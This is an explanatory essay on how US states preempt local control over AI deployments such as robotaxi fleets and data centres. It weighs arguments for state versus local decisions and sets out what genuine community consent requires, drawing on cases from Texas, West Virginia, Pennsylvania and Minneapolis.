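# Community consent for AI deployments that local governments cannot block

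## Who approves AI deployments, and how local control is removed

An AI deployment puts an AI system, or a facility built to run AI, into use in a particular place. Examples include a fleet of driverless taxis in a city and a data centre on farmland. In the United States, the decisive approval often comes from a state or federal body (a higher-level regulator), and the affected city or county may have no legal power to refuse. Community consent, in the strict sense, is a free and informed yes from a body or vote entitled to speak for the community, where a no would have had effect. Where a no has no effect, the people affected can still have a voice, meaning an assured way to influence the decision, but somebody has to create it.

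Governments have faced the same problem for decades when trying to place landfills, hazardous-waste plants and nuclear repositories in communities that did not want them. Researchers who studied those attempts call the subject facility siting, meaning the process of choosing and approving a place for a facility that serves many people and burdens its neighbours. How far their findings apply to AI depends on who can approve a deployment and what kind of deployment it is.

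### Two deployments and their permits

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself with no human driver on board. Waymo, the best-known operator, had driverless operations in 11 US cities in July 2026, according to Axios' *Writing robotaxi rules in real time* (2026). Traditionally, the federal government oversees vehicle safety standards, states issue driver's licences and local governments regulate the use of roads. A driverless car falls under all three, and as of July Congress had passed no law setting out which level of government decides what. To enter a new city, a company needs cars that meet federal standards (a car without a steering wheel or pedals needs a federal exemption) and whatever permission the state requires for driving without a human. It needs a city permit only if the state lets the city require one.

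The data centre case comes from Hood County, Texas, a rural county of 62,000 people where developers have proposed eight data centres on more than 7,600 acres. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported on one of them, a 2,100-acre project called Comanche Circle. No single body approves the whole project. A power plant on the site would need a state air permit. The developer went to the local water district's board for groundwater, and getting electricity from the grid requires a request to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, the state's main grid operator. The county reviews a "concept plan", but only because a 1999 state law gave it special powers to protect the watershed that feeds Lake Granbury. The developer argues that the county had no right to ask for the plan.

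Residents packed the meetings of the county's governing commissioners, who had little information about the projects. Six of the seven proposals they had received gave no estimate of power use. In January 2026 the commissioners gave Comanche Circle conditional approval. In February they twice voted 3–2 against a moratorium (a temporary pause on new projects). On the day of the first vote, state senator Paul Bettencourt had asked the attorney general to investigate any county that attempted one. The commissioners then used their remaining powers to cut the share of a property that buildings and paving may cover from 50% to 10%, and to revoke their approval of a different data centre after a water utility board refused to supply it. The developer of that data centre sued. A second lawsuit accused the county of illegally delaying two more projects, and both cases were pending in June.

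### Where a city or county gets its powers

The US Constitution does not mention cities or counties. States create them and decide what they may do. Under the older, narrower arrangement, a local government has only the powers the state legislature has expressly given it, and courts resolve doubts against it. Under the broader arrangement, called home rule, the state lets a city make its own laws on local matters without asking permission each time, so long as those laws do not conflict with state law. The local power that matters most for a building is zoning, the power to divide land into districts and decide which uses each district allows.

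Texas has 352 home-rule cities, which can write their own zoning codes, but its counties typically cannot block development. Robert Paterson, a land-use professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the state treats counties as "rural toddlers that can't be trusted with full powers". Developers have responded by looking outside city limits. Only 12% of the state's existing data centres stand on unincorporated land, but nearly half of the planned ones would.

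San Marcos is a test of how much home rule lets a city control. *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers* (Ma, 2026) reports that the city council voted 4–3 on June 16, 2026 to define data centres in its zoning code and make them ineligible for every part of the city. No project was pending inside the city, but at least two developers had proposed data centres just outside it, in parts of Hays County where the county commissioners had been able to pass only a non-binding resolution.

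Even the city's ban may not hold, because Bettencourt plans to challenge it under two state laws. A 2023 statute, which opponents nicknamed the "Death Star" law, restricts local rules that contradict state law, and a 2025 statute, House Bill 2559, limits how long a city can suspend development. Land-use experts said House Bill 2559 does not apply because San Marcos rezoned rather than declaring a moratorium. They were less sure about the 2023 law because it remains unclear which local rules it forbids. Lockhart and Kerrville instead wrote zoning rules that they hope are strict enough to work like a ban without attracting a lawsuit.

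### The forms preemption takes

Bettencourt is invoking preemption, in which a higher government's law removes or limits a local government's power to regulate something. The most direct form is an express ban on local rules. In 2023 Arkansas lawmakers, hoping to attract cryptocurrency mining, barred local governments from passing ordinances to control the mines, which the bill called "data centers". LexisNexis reported that a state senator was soon pressing for a special session to reconsider the law because of noise from the mines.

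A state can also take over permitting. *Uniformity vs. Authority* (Pennsylvania Municipal League, 2026) describes a proposal under which the state's environmental agency would select sites for data centres and then run land-development approval, the construction process and inspections. Applicants would still have to attach a zoning clearance, presumably from the municipality, but the municipality's elected body would lose its usual review.

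Under a third arrangement, the local government decides first and the state can overrule it. In Massachusetts, a company that fails to get a local permit for an energy facility has long been able to ask the state's Energy Facilities Siting Board to grant the approval instead. This leaves more room for local consent than a ban does, because an appeal takes time and the developer therefore has a reason to deal with the town. But the town bargains knowing that its refusal is not final.

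Finally, a state can punish local governments that legislate anyway. The Local Solutions Support Center, in *2026 Mid-Session Trends in State Preemption* (2026), gives two examples from outside AI: an Idaho bill to fine municipalities $2,000 a day for flying an unapproved flag, and a Missouri bill with daily fines for cities that adopt "sanctuary" policies on immigration. The Center is an advocacy group that opposes what it calls abusive preemption.

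A developer's lawsuit can have much the same effect as a fine. In May 2026, Hill County, Texas, passed what appears to be the state's first county moratorium on data centres. A developer sued for $100 million in damages, and the commissioners unanimously rescinded the measure two weeks after adopting it (Goldenstein, 2026). They replaced it with a checklist for developers. The county's chief official still counted the pause as a success because some of the less desirable projects had left in the meantime. A Michigan town that had voted to limit data centres settled with a developer and let the facility go ahead, according to Texas Standard's *Rural Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*.

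Preemption can also be partial. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* notes that some states leave permits to municipalities but require faster processing or narrow the grounds for denying one. Those municipalities still have the formal power to refuse, but can no longer use it in many cases.

### Robotaxis: three legal situations

The National Association of City Transportation Officials, known as NACTO, advises cities on how to prepare for driverless fleets. Its guide, NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here*, sorts cities into three common situations:

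- *Fully preempted.* The state explicitly prohibits local governments from regulating any part of robotaxi testing or operations. Texas and Florida are examples.
- *State-led.* The state runs a permitting process that supersedes local authority to do so. California works this way, over San Francisco's objections.
- *Framework in progress.* The state is interested but concerned, and will probably create a permitting process that gives local governments some authority. NACTO names Washington and Illinois.

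The last of these rests on a forecast that events in 2026 went against. Axios reported that bills on autonomous vehicles had failed by July in Washington and Illinois, as well as in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon and Virginia. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reports that labour groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO used worries about jobs, road safety and local control to block bills that would have helped the industry. When a state bill fails, no statute clearly forbids or allows a city to act.

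In the spring of 2026, Minnesota legislators of both parties agreed that the state needed rules for driverless cars but could not agree on what they should be. According to MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026), it was unclear whether cities had the legal authority to step in. Waymo was already testing in Minneapolis with people behind the wheel and no paying passengers. The city council took up an ordinance that would have required every autonomous rideshare vehicle to carry a human safety monitor, licensed to drive and paid at least the minimum wage, starting in October 2027. Supporters wanted to protect the jobs of thousands of rideshare drivers and gain time for study.

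The council approved the ordinance on October 1, and Mayor Jacob Frey announced his veto the next day (Longworth, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*, 2026). On October 15 the council voted 7–5 on an override, which needed nine votes, so the ordinance did not become law (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). Its backers promised another attempt, and the council in neighbouring St. Paul had just ordered a study of possible rules (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026).

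No state law stopped Minneapolis, but Mayor Frey thought the measure amounted to an indirect ban, and his spokesperson also called it "a bait for the state to come in and pre-empt us". The prospect of preemption was thus one argument against using a power the city might have had, though it is hard to say how much it mattered compared with the mayor's objections to the rule itself. In July, Portland and New Orleans were drafting their own ordinances, and a bill before the council in Washington, D.C. would cap the number of robotaxis and tax their operators 15 cents per mile.

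### Data centres: state bans and local moratoriums

West Virginia has gone furthest in removing local control over data centres. Its House Bill 2014 took effect on July 11, 2025 (The Intelligencer, 2025). Once the state's Secretary of Commerce certifies a project as a "high impact data center", the statute, the West Virginia Legislature's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects*, forbids counties and municipalities to limit the project's creation or operation "in any way". The ban explicitly covers zoning, noise and lighting rules, building permits, inspections and licences, and it overrides home rule. The statute also cancels any requirement in state law that a municipality consent to state or county actions concerning the project, such as creating special tax districts to finance development. The data centre must still follow the state building code and pay local taxes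 and service fees on the same terms as other businesses, and it must still be given police and fire protection.

According to the West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy's *West Virginia's New Data Center Law Takes Money and Power* (2025), the law sends most of the property tax revenue from data centres to the state. A host community, meaning the municipality or group of residents where a facility is placed, therefore loses its say and much of the money that might have compensated for that loss. Residents had 30 days to comment in writing on the state's certification rules. This was consultation, which means asking people for their views while leaving the decision to others.

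A 2026 bill in the West Virginia Legislature would have let counties and municipalities make their own rules again, but it did not succeed. Mountain State Spotlight, a local newsroom, reported in a February 2026 headline that lawmakers had rejected efforts to restore local control, according to a news digest from the Local Solutions Support Center.

In Pennsylvania, House Bill 502, part of Governor Josh Shapiro's energy plan, would create a state board to approve large energy projects, which data centres will need. Inside Climate News' *As Tech Groups Predict Huge Pennsylvania Data-Center Growth* reported that critics feared such bills would reduce local authority. Senate Bill 939 would limit local zoning and land-development rules for data centres of 50 megawatts or more, according to the Lehigh Valley Press' *Township opposes state bill affecting local zoning authority* (2026), and the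 supervisors of Upper Macungie Township voted to send their state senator a letter opposing it. The last step recorded in BillSponsor's *Pennsylvania Senate Bill 939* (2025) is a committee amendment on February 4, 2026.

Sources disagree about whether a third bill, House Bill 2151, counts as preemption. Data & Society (2026), a nonprofit that studies the social effects of data and AI, treats it as preemption because it is part of a wider push to standardise local zoning. Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Data Centers* describes it as a set of model ordinances that municipalities "could use". If so, the bill takes no power away, and a small township without a planning lawyer might welcome it. Whether it counts as preemption depends on whether a municipality may depart from the model without penalty.

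Pennsylvania Democrats who flipped seats in the November 2026 election say they will make regulating data centres a priority in 2027 (Rizzo, 2026, *Data Center Outrage Swept Pennsylvania Democrats Into Office. What Comes Next?*). The two-year legislative session closed at the end of November, so any of these bills that had not passed must be reintroduced.

The Local Solutions Support Center was tracking nearly 850 preemption bills in state legislatures by about March 2026, as many as in all of 2025, on subjects from vaccination to voting. In *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), it separately counted 12 AI bills in nine states as of late April, of which four had failed and two were moving. The Center gives no count of bills that remove local control over data centres, so neither number measures the kind of preemption West Virginia has adopted.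 Both numbers also count bills, most of which never become law.

Meanwhile, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centres. It notes that most of these measures are meant to give governments time to write development standards and are not outright bans. The law firm McGuireWoods counted more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions in its alert to developers, *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans that local bodies in California had passed or proposed between June and late October. Estimates of the money at stake are rough. McGuireWoods puts the projects that local governments have blocked or delayed at $64 billion, while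 The Regulatory Review gives $156 billion for 2025 alone.

State legislatures have also become less supportive of data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reviewed 473 data centre bills from the 2026 legislatures, including Congress, and found that almost 90% tried to address or investigate problems caused by data centres, or at least showed less enthusiasm for them. Only 47 had passed by the end of July, of which 16 imposed new regulations and nine reduced incentives. Some of the bills would strengthen local zoning power or require local governments to use it. New York's governor imposed a statewide moratorium, and Maine's legislature passed one that the governor vetoed because it made no exception for a project already approved.

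A statewide pause gives many residents the result they want, but the state still makes the decision. A later governor or legislature can lift the pause without asking the county, and a county that would welcome a data centre has no say either. Whether a community can consent depends on who has the power to decide, not on whether state policy favours data centres.

### AI software and the federal position

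Some AI deployments need no new building or vehicle, such as a program that screens tenants for a landlord or face recognition in a shop. Several of the bills on the Local Solutions Support Center's list would make it harder for a city council to restrict these uses. Five, in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, would protect a "right to compute", and most follow a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators. Most of the five would require any local action that restricts AI to meet a very high legal standard, and "action" is broad enough to cover a fee, a permit condition or a test as well as an ordinance.

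The Center says that Illinois House Bill 5221 would preempt all local regulation related to AI. The passage it quotes is narrower. It would make the regulation of personal data processing an exclusive state power and expressly deny that power to home-rule cities. That would still cover many uses of AI, including tenant screening and face recognition, because they use personal data.

The federal government could in principle preempt state and local rules together, but it has not done so for AI generally. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws failed in July 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*. In December 2025, a presidential executive order called for a legislative proposal to preempt state AI laws. Such an order does not repeal state law. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State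 AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), only an act of Congress can fully stop state AI laws. Congress had passed no such act as of early December 2026.

The executive order exempts state data centre laws from the proposed preemption. But according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank cited by The Regulatory Review, the order also tells federal agencies to look for funds they could withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws, and that part has no such exemption. At least one member of Congress wants to give local governments more power. Rep. Rob Bresnahan's office, in *Rep. Bresnahan introduces bill to give local municipalities power* (2026), announced a bill to curb corporate lawsuits against municipalities that reject data centres.

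### A facility, a moving service and software

Almost everything researchers know about siting concerns facilities that stay in one place. A data centre is a clear example. Its neighbours are easy to identify, and the largest decision is made once, before construction, while the developer still needs land, water and power. That decision is very hard to undo later. The effects of a data centre can still cross boundaries, as when neighbouring counties share a river or an aquifer. The affected community, meaning everyone who bears the deployment's local effects, may therefore be larger than the host community.

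Most of a robotaxi fleet's effects occur where the cars drive rather than at its depots. In July 2026 the head of the federal vehicle-safety agency wrote to developers about robotaxis that had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters, Axios reported. Nobody could have asked the affected neighbourhoods for consent in advance, because nobody knew where these incidents would happen. The company can also change the fleet's size, territory and software from month to month, so consent given at launch would cover less and less of what residents live with. However, withdrawing a fleet costs less than dismantling a data centre. For a moving service, the power to review and limit operations may therefore matter more than a vote before launch.

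The idea of a host community is hardest to apply to software, because there is no site to negotiate over. The tenants a screening program rejects may live all over a city and not know the program exists, and the supplier can update it everywhere at once.

The differences also affect what a community would be consenting to. Bernard observes that some activists oppose data centres because they object to AI itself, but that such objections are almost entirely absent from state bills, which treat a data centre as a physical installation whatever it computes. A county that accepts one has agreed to a large building that uses a lot of power and water, but not to the AI systems that run inside it. Most of the people who use those systems or are subject to them live elsewhere. Evidence from landfills and nuclear repositories can help in understanding consent to the building, but it needs more care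 when applied to the taxi fleet and is of little use for the software.

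## Arguments for and against deciding above the local level

The main reason for letting a state overrule a town is a collective-action problem, a situation in which each party does what suits it and all of them end up worse off. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The benefits of a deployment reach far beyond the town that hosts it.
2. Most of its costs fall inside the town.
3. Each town, counting only its own gains and losses, therefore refuses a deployment that all of them need.
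4. The decision should therefore belong to a body that answers to everyone, such as the state government.

Supporters usually add that companies need uniform rules and that state agencies have more technical expertise than towns.

American states have acted on this argument most often in housing, where local zoning has let existing residents keep new homes out, which critics call NIMBYism (from "not in my back yard"). Christian Britschgi explains in the libertarian magazine Reason that housing advocates moved decisions to the states because local governments have stronger incentives to oppose new homes. He thinks the strategy has worked fairly well, producing more backyard units and more apartments on former commercial land. Some states have done the same for energy. E&E News' *Capital control* reports that Democratic state lawmakers in Michigan used statewide standards to override rural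 counties that were blocking solar projects.

### Waymo's safety record

Robotaxis provide the strongest evidence that an AI deployment can have large benefits. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in five urban areas, where its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. This is 82% fewer, or about 841 crashes avoided. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% less common.

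Waymo's crash counts come from reports that federal rules require it to file and that outside researchers can check. The figure for human drivers is less certain. Waymo starts from police records, adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which a federal estimate puts at 32% of all injury crashes. The human figures exclude freeways, and Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists.

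The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's figure. The reduction was 68% for all police-reportable crashes, but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, based on a small sample. IIHS also warned that federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The evidence therefore supports Waymo's present service, but a state law that allows robotaxis usually allows every operator.

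Robotaxis' safety record is a good reason to allow the service but a weaker reason to take the decision away from cities, because most of the avoided crashes would have happened on those cities' own streets. The first premise applies only when a city ignores a benefit because outsiders receive it, and here the outsiders are mainly commuters and visitors. A council that keeps robotaxis out to protect drivers' jobs gives up a safety benefit that would go mostly to its own residents. A state that thinks the council is making a mistake is claiming to understand the city's interests better than the city does.

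### Whether anyone needs a particular data centre

Data centres fit the second premise better. Zwick (2026) compares them with fracking in *Something Wired This Way Comes*, drawing on fieldwork with municipal planners in five states that produce gas from the Marcellus Shale. Zwick argues that data centres impose the same local burdens, including heavy water use, constant noise and roads damaged during construction, and bring few permanent jobs. In Pennsylvania, developers have proposed seven major projects in Archbald, a borough of 7,508 people. One would have 588 backup diesel generators, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Data Center Regulation or Not in Pennsylvania*.

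When a town accepts a data centre, households far away may pay more for power, which is a reason to decide at a higher level even where the town is willing. Data centres account for much of the growth in demand on PJM, the regional grid that serves Pennsylvania and a dozen other states. Their effect on electricity prices has received more political attention than their effects on host communities.

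Towns often refuse, as the third premise predicts. *Pennsylvania's Power* (Sum and Woluchem, 2026), a policy brief for Data & Society, uses Hazle Township as its main example. The township's supervisors voted unanimously in November 2025 to reject a 1,300-acre data centre campus that Governor Shapiro had promoted. More than 100 residents attended, many of them worried about utility bills and an estimated water use of nearly 2.8 million gallons a day. The developer appealed to the courts. In North Coventry Township, the supervisors voted 3–2 against a building that would have employed six people.

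It is less clear that everyone needs what these towns refused. A region that rejects every hazardous-waste plant still has to store its waste somewhere worse or send it to somebody else, whereas residents of a region that rejects every data centre can go on using AI systems that run in another state. Any shortage of computing capacity would be national, and most individual sites are replaceable, though a retired power station with a grid connection may be an exception. Many proposed projects are also speculative, according to the Kleinman Center, and the public loses nothing when a town refuses one that would never have been built.

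Some supporters argue that local decisions about data centres affect the whole country. In *The Digital Future Is Being Decided by Local Politics*, an article in the trade publication Data Center Post, a former elected official from Westchester County, New York, writes that these decisions "are shaping our global competitiveness". President Trump said in August 2026 that communities that reject data centres will "end up being backwards and poor". His claim is about the communities' own interests, so even if it is right, it gives them a reason to accept data centres but does not show that anyone should overrule them.

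The fourth premise, that a body answering to everyone will take everyone's losses into account, can fail because a legislature can please a large majority who each gain a little at the expense of a few thousand people who lose a lot. It is also unclear how far up the decision should move, because if a town is too small to judge a national need, so is a state. Britschgi observes that governors are now joining the local crackdown on data centres, and looks to the federal government as the centres' remaining source of support.

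### Uniform rules and technical expertise

The argument for uniform rules is strongest for services that cross local boundaries. When Texas was considering a statewide law for ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft in 2017, state senator Charles Schwertner said that "people don't live, work or play in only one city" (Insurance Journal, 2017). According to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill, the existing city rules were "often arbitrary and onerous" and might stop companies from growing or from serving some areas.

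A car's software should not have to change at a city limit, but the use of a particular kerb or the closure of a street for a concert is a local matter. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 100* made the regulation of ride-hailing an exclusive state power, but it still let airports and cruise terminals set their own rules and fees, and let cities apply ordinary traffic rules and make agreements with the companies for large events. Uniformity can also be a reason to decide at the federal level rather than the state level. Will Carry, a New York City transport official, suggested that the federal government should certify driverless cars as ready for difficult streets, so that companies would not face different criteria in each city. A data centre stays in one place, so uniform rules mainly save its developer the trouble of learning each town's code.

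Higher-level regulators can hire engineers that a township cannot afford, but their expertise may not cover what happens on the street. San Francisco officials complained for years about robotaxis that stalled in traffic or drove into fire scenes. In August 2023 a California regulator still let Waymo and Cruise carry paying passengers throughout the city at any hour. In October a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian, and another state agency suspended the company's permit. Viktoriya Wise of the city's transport agency said in Route Fifty's *City officials plead for more say in how AVs are deployed* that the state had never explained its criteria for allowing round-the-clock service. She also said that state regulators now admitted the city had been right.

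### The case for local decision

The opposing case also has several premises:

1. Local people know things about the place that a distant regulator does not.
2. The worst harm falls on them, so their judgement should carry extra weight.
3. They can hold a council member to account more easily than a state agency.
4. When places adopt different rules, everyone can learn which ones work.
5. Industry has more influence in state capitals, where it can win with one law what it would otherwise have to win town by town.

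San Francisco's complaints drew on local knowledge. Nashville's transport department has such knowledge too, because it manages streets where, according to its director, Diana Alarcon, a million people can crowd into six blocks. But state law barred the city from regulating driverless cars, and Alarcon learned from a newspaper that they were coming. Companies can also lose when local knowledge goes unused. A Seattle official recalled that scooter companies that shared data with the city before large events could position their vehicles and saw ridership soar, while ride-hailing cars sat in traffic.

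The premise about concentrated harm rests on the moral judgement that a heavy loss to one person matters more than the same total loss spread thinly over many. Most people accept something like this, but it supports giving the neighbours' interests extra weight, or compensating them, as much as it supports letting them decide. It is easier to observe whom people hold accountable. Stephanie Dock of the transport department in Washington, D.C., said that when something goes wrong on a city street, "it's your city council member" that people call.

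Hung (2026) argues in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that states serve as testing grounds for new law. The ten-year federal ban, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1, would in Hung's view have stopped them from experimenting. Hung writes mainly about states, but Zwick applies similar reasoning to towns, urging planners to use the rules that fracking communities developed. Places can learn from these differences only if somebody compares the results, and a small town rarely has the staff to do so.

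Austin is the best-known example of industry influence. In 2016 its voters kept a rule requiring fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers, although Uber and Lyft had reportedly spent $9 million to get it repealed. Both companies left the city. The 2017 Texas law then overrode the rule (Insurance Journal, 2017), giving the companies what voters had refused them. But local governments can be easier to pressure than legislatures. Hill County's commissioners, for example, dropped their moratorium after a single developer sued.

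### Parochialism, exclusion and unequal capacity

Critics of local control argue first that a council answers to its own voters, so it has little reason to consider the commuters, future residents or patients in another county who would benefit from a deployment. The history of housing supports this argument. Exclusionary zoning, which keeps out poorer people by keeping out cheaper homes, relied on the same legal power that towns now use against data centres. The American Planning Association's *State Limits on Local Zoning* (2026) describes a wide range of recent state laws on residential zoning, some of which directly limit the power to exclude certain types of housing. Anyone who supports those laws accepts that states should sometimes overrule local governments.

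Unlike rejecting apartments, rejecting a data centre doesn't deny any group of people the chance to live in the town. But if towns with good lawyers refuse and their neighbours cannot, data centres are likely to end up in the places least able to resist or bargain. Pennsylvania gives zoning power mainly to its more than 2,500 municipalities, many of them small. According to Sum and Woluchem, state senator Katie Muth warned that non-disclosure agreements and lawsuits increasingly shape these municipalities' decisions about data centres. The Kleinman Center says that municipalities "don't always make good decisions". They may be as likely to approve a bad project as to refuse a good one.

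### The growth of preemption and the positions people take

States override local governments more often than they used to. Richard Briffault, a law professor at Columbia, dates the change to the late 1990s, with further increases in the 2010s and in the last few years (*Preemption of City Authority in America*, 2023). He calls it the "new preemption" because it replaces local preferences with the state's across many subjects.

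Both parties seem to favour local control when they expect to like the local result. According to *Land Use Preemption in 2025*, a study by the National Association of Counties (NACo), legislators in 40 states introduced 511 bills that year to preempt counties' power over land. About 27% became law, roughly the normal rate for state bills. Home rule did not visibly protect counties, since the bills passed more often in home-rule states (32%) than in the others (22%). Democrats controlled six of the ten legislatures with the most bills. By contrast, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Workplace Policy Echoes in States’ 2026 Preemption Bills* (2026) describes measures on employment and discrimination that came almost entirely from Republicans, including a Tennessee law that bars local governments from regulating private employment in any way.

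Scholars may exaggerate how weak cities have become. Quinton Lucas was a law professor before he became mayor of Kansas City, Missouri, and expected to "fight hard and fail often". Lucas and Schreiber (2024) report that the city instead had a series of successes, including a ban on gun possession by minors, a $75 million housing fund and a new airport terminal. But this is one mayor's account, and companies are less likely to lobby the state legislature against a housing fund or an airport than against a rule restricting their business.

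Unions have mostly sided with cities on robotaxis, and they cited local control when they helped block state bills in 2026. Drivers' jobs are a central concern for them, so they would presumably accept a state law requiring human drivers everywhere.

Sum and Woluchem make the fullest case for local authority over data centres, arguing in their brief that local governments are best placed to balance public concern about a project against the community's needs, and that states should support local decisions. They also note that an amendment to Pennsylvania's Senate Bill 939 removed the provisions that would have overridden local zoning, which made the bill less of a threat than its critics had feared. But they also welcome proposals for a statewide moratorium because a pause would give local leaders time. A moratorium would take the choice away from a township that wanted a data centre, so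 Sum and Woluchem are partly defending local authority and partly trying to restrain data centres.

### Replacing local rules and removing them

A state can replace local rules with its own or remove them without replacing them. The collective-action argument, that a wider body should weigh the costs and benefits, supports only replacement, because nobody weighs them if the state bans local rules without writing any. Michigan replaced county rules on solar farms with statewide standards. West Virginia's law on data centres came closer to simple removal, and in February 2026 the state's House passed new development rules without water protections, according to a headline in a digest from the Local Solutions Support Center. Pennsylvania's Senate Bill 991 would also have weakened the state's own review, by letting construction on preapproved sites begin on an engineer's certification before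 the state had issued permits. Hung likewise criticises the failed federal ban as "barren of substitute oversight".

Wheelchair access to ride-hailing is a good test because the laws before and after preemption are easy to compare. In 2014, Houston set up a task force with disability groups, taxi firms and ride-hailing companies. The council unanimously adopted its recommendations in October 2015, and every vehicle-for-hire company then had to provide a way to serve wheelchair users. Maria Town, who directed the mayor's office for people with disabilities, wrote in TribTalk's *Don’t take away city rights to provide transportation options for all* (2017) that Uber and Lyft had supported the ordinance.

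The 2017 state law ended that duty. Houston could no longer require accessible service, and complaints were to go to a state department, according to a city statement quoted in Click2Houston's *Houstonians worry about Ridesharing Bill* (2017). The state set weaker requirements instead. Companies must forbid drivers to refuse passengers with service animals, and may not charge disabled passengers extra. They must also let passengers ask for a wheelchair-accessible vehicle and, if they cannot provide one, direct the passenger to another provider, "if available". Each company also had to run an accessibility pilot for two years in one of its four largest Texas markets. Companies had to report waiting times and the number of wheelchair rides, according to *Accessibility Pilot Programs*, from the state licensing department (TDLR). Legislators could have used those figures to judge whether the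 weaker duty was working. The statute did not require the service to continue after the pilot.

Texas replaced a duty to provide rides with a duty to make referrals. Robotaxi companies have even less of a duty, because the current text of the law on FindLaw exempts companies that use automated vehicles from the pilot.

Wheelchair Travel's *Autonomous Taxis Won't Be Accessible With Laws Like These* reports that Waymo started in Atlanta with no option for wheelchair users, because Georgia law barred the city from requiring one and the state had not done so itself. The article also says that Florida's ride-hailing law contains nothing on wheelchair accessibility, which overstates the gap. The title of the act, as passed by the Florida Legislature (2017), lists provisions on passengers with physical disabilities and on companies that contract to provide paratransit (transport for people who cannot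 use ordinary buses). A related bill, the Florida Senate's *SB 340* (2017), shows that the first provision was a ban on extra charges. The ban protects passengers from higher fares but does not supply accessible cars, so the article's practical point stands.

### The final decision and the local voice

Both cases are partly right, and much of the disagreement between them disappears once the question of who makes the final decision is separated from whether the people affected have a voice in it. Effects that cross boundaries and the need for a common vehicle standard, at least where that need is real, are reasons for a state or national body to make the final decision. Local knowledge and concentrated harm are reasons to give the people affected a voice, whoever decides.

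Residents can lack a say even when their local government has the power to block a project. A township may have full power to refuse a data centre while a non-disclosure agreement keeps its residents from learning about the project until it is too late to object. A state can also make the final decision and still give a city real influence. Tennessee, for example, could keep its power to approve robotaxis but require companies to give Nashville notice, share their data with the city and answer its objections before the first car arrives. Nestor Davidson, an urban law scholar at Harvard, discusses this kind of shared governance in the American Planning Association's *Governance, Preemption, and the Importance of Protecting Local Representation with Nestor Davidson*, while acknowledging the failings of local politics.

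## What consent means for a community

Officials and developers sometimes treat a well-attended hearing, or the absence of a lawsuit, as a sign that a community has agreed to a project. Neither shows that it has. A community's yes counts as consent only if it meets five conditions:

- *Information.* People understand the risks and benefits well enough to decide.
- *Freedom from pressure.* Nobody obtains the yes through threats, manipulation or an offer that the community is too desperate to refuse.
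- *Authority to speak.* The yes comes from a body or a vote entitled to answer for the community on this question.
- *A definite object.* People know what they are agreeing to, including its size and how long it will last.
- *A no that has effect.* If the community had refused, the project would not have gone ahead there.

The community's consent also has to come before the decision. Most of these conditions appear in the work of Tuler and Webler, two social scientists who study nuclear-waste siting. In *A better way to store nuclear waste* (2021), they also suggest that people need not know as much as experts, but should know enough that the results of their decision are reasonably close to what they expected when they made it.

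A community's consent must be to something specific. According to Tuler and Webler, a company that wanted to store nuclear waste in Texas argued that the local community had consented because a narrow majority had approved a bond issue, but nobody had asked the voters whether they wanted a radioactive-waste site in their county. In Hood County, six of seven data centre proposals gave no estimate of power use, so the commissioners could not have given informed consent to those six even if they had wanted to host them.

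Pressure is harder to judge. The developer that sued Hill County had a legal right to sue and may have been correct about the law. But if a small county drops a moratorium because it cannot risk losing the case, its decision is weak evidence of whether residents want the data centre.

A refusal can also have some effect without being final, as when a Massachusetts town turns down an energy facility that the state can still approve. The town has some bargaining power, but any later agreement is not consent in the strict sense.

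### Consultation, acceptance and social licence

Consultation is something officials do, whereas acceptance is an attitude. People accept a robotaxi service if they are content to have it on their streets, whether or not anybody asked them. They acquiesce if they put up with it because opposing it seems useless or too burdensome. Acceptance and acquiescence are easy to confuse because few people come to public meetings in either case. A lack of protest is especially weak evidence of acceptance where a state has removed local control, since residents have less reason to take the time to object.

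"Social licence" is a looser term for the continuing approval or tolerance that a company needs from local people to operate without serious trouble. A reader of the newsletter demnext explains in a comment that the term is appealing because it treats the people who bear a project's burdens as the source of legitimacy, rather than the institutions that approve it. But no particular body grants a social licence and there is no procedure for refusing one, so a company can claim to have it until protests become expensive.

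A community can accept a deployment without having consented to it, and can consent to one that many residents don't accept. A city's residents may like a service that their council had no power to refuse, and a county that votes 51–49 to host a data centre has consented even though almost half its voters opposed it.

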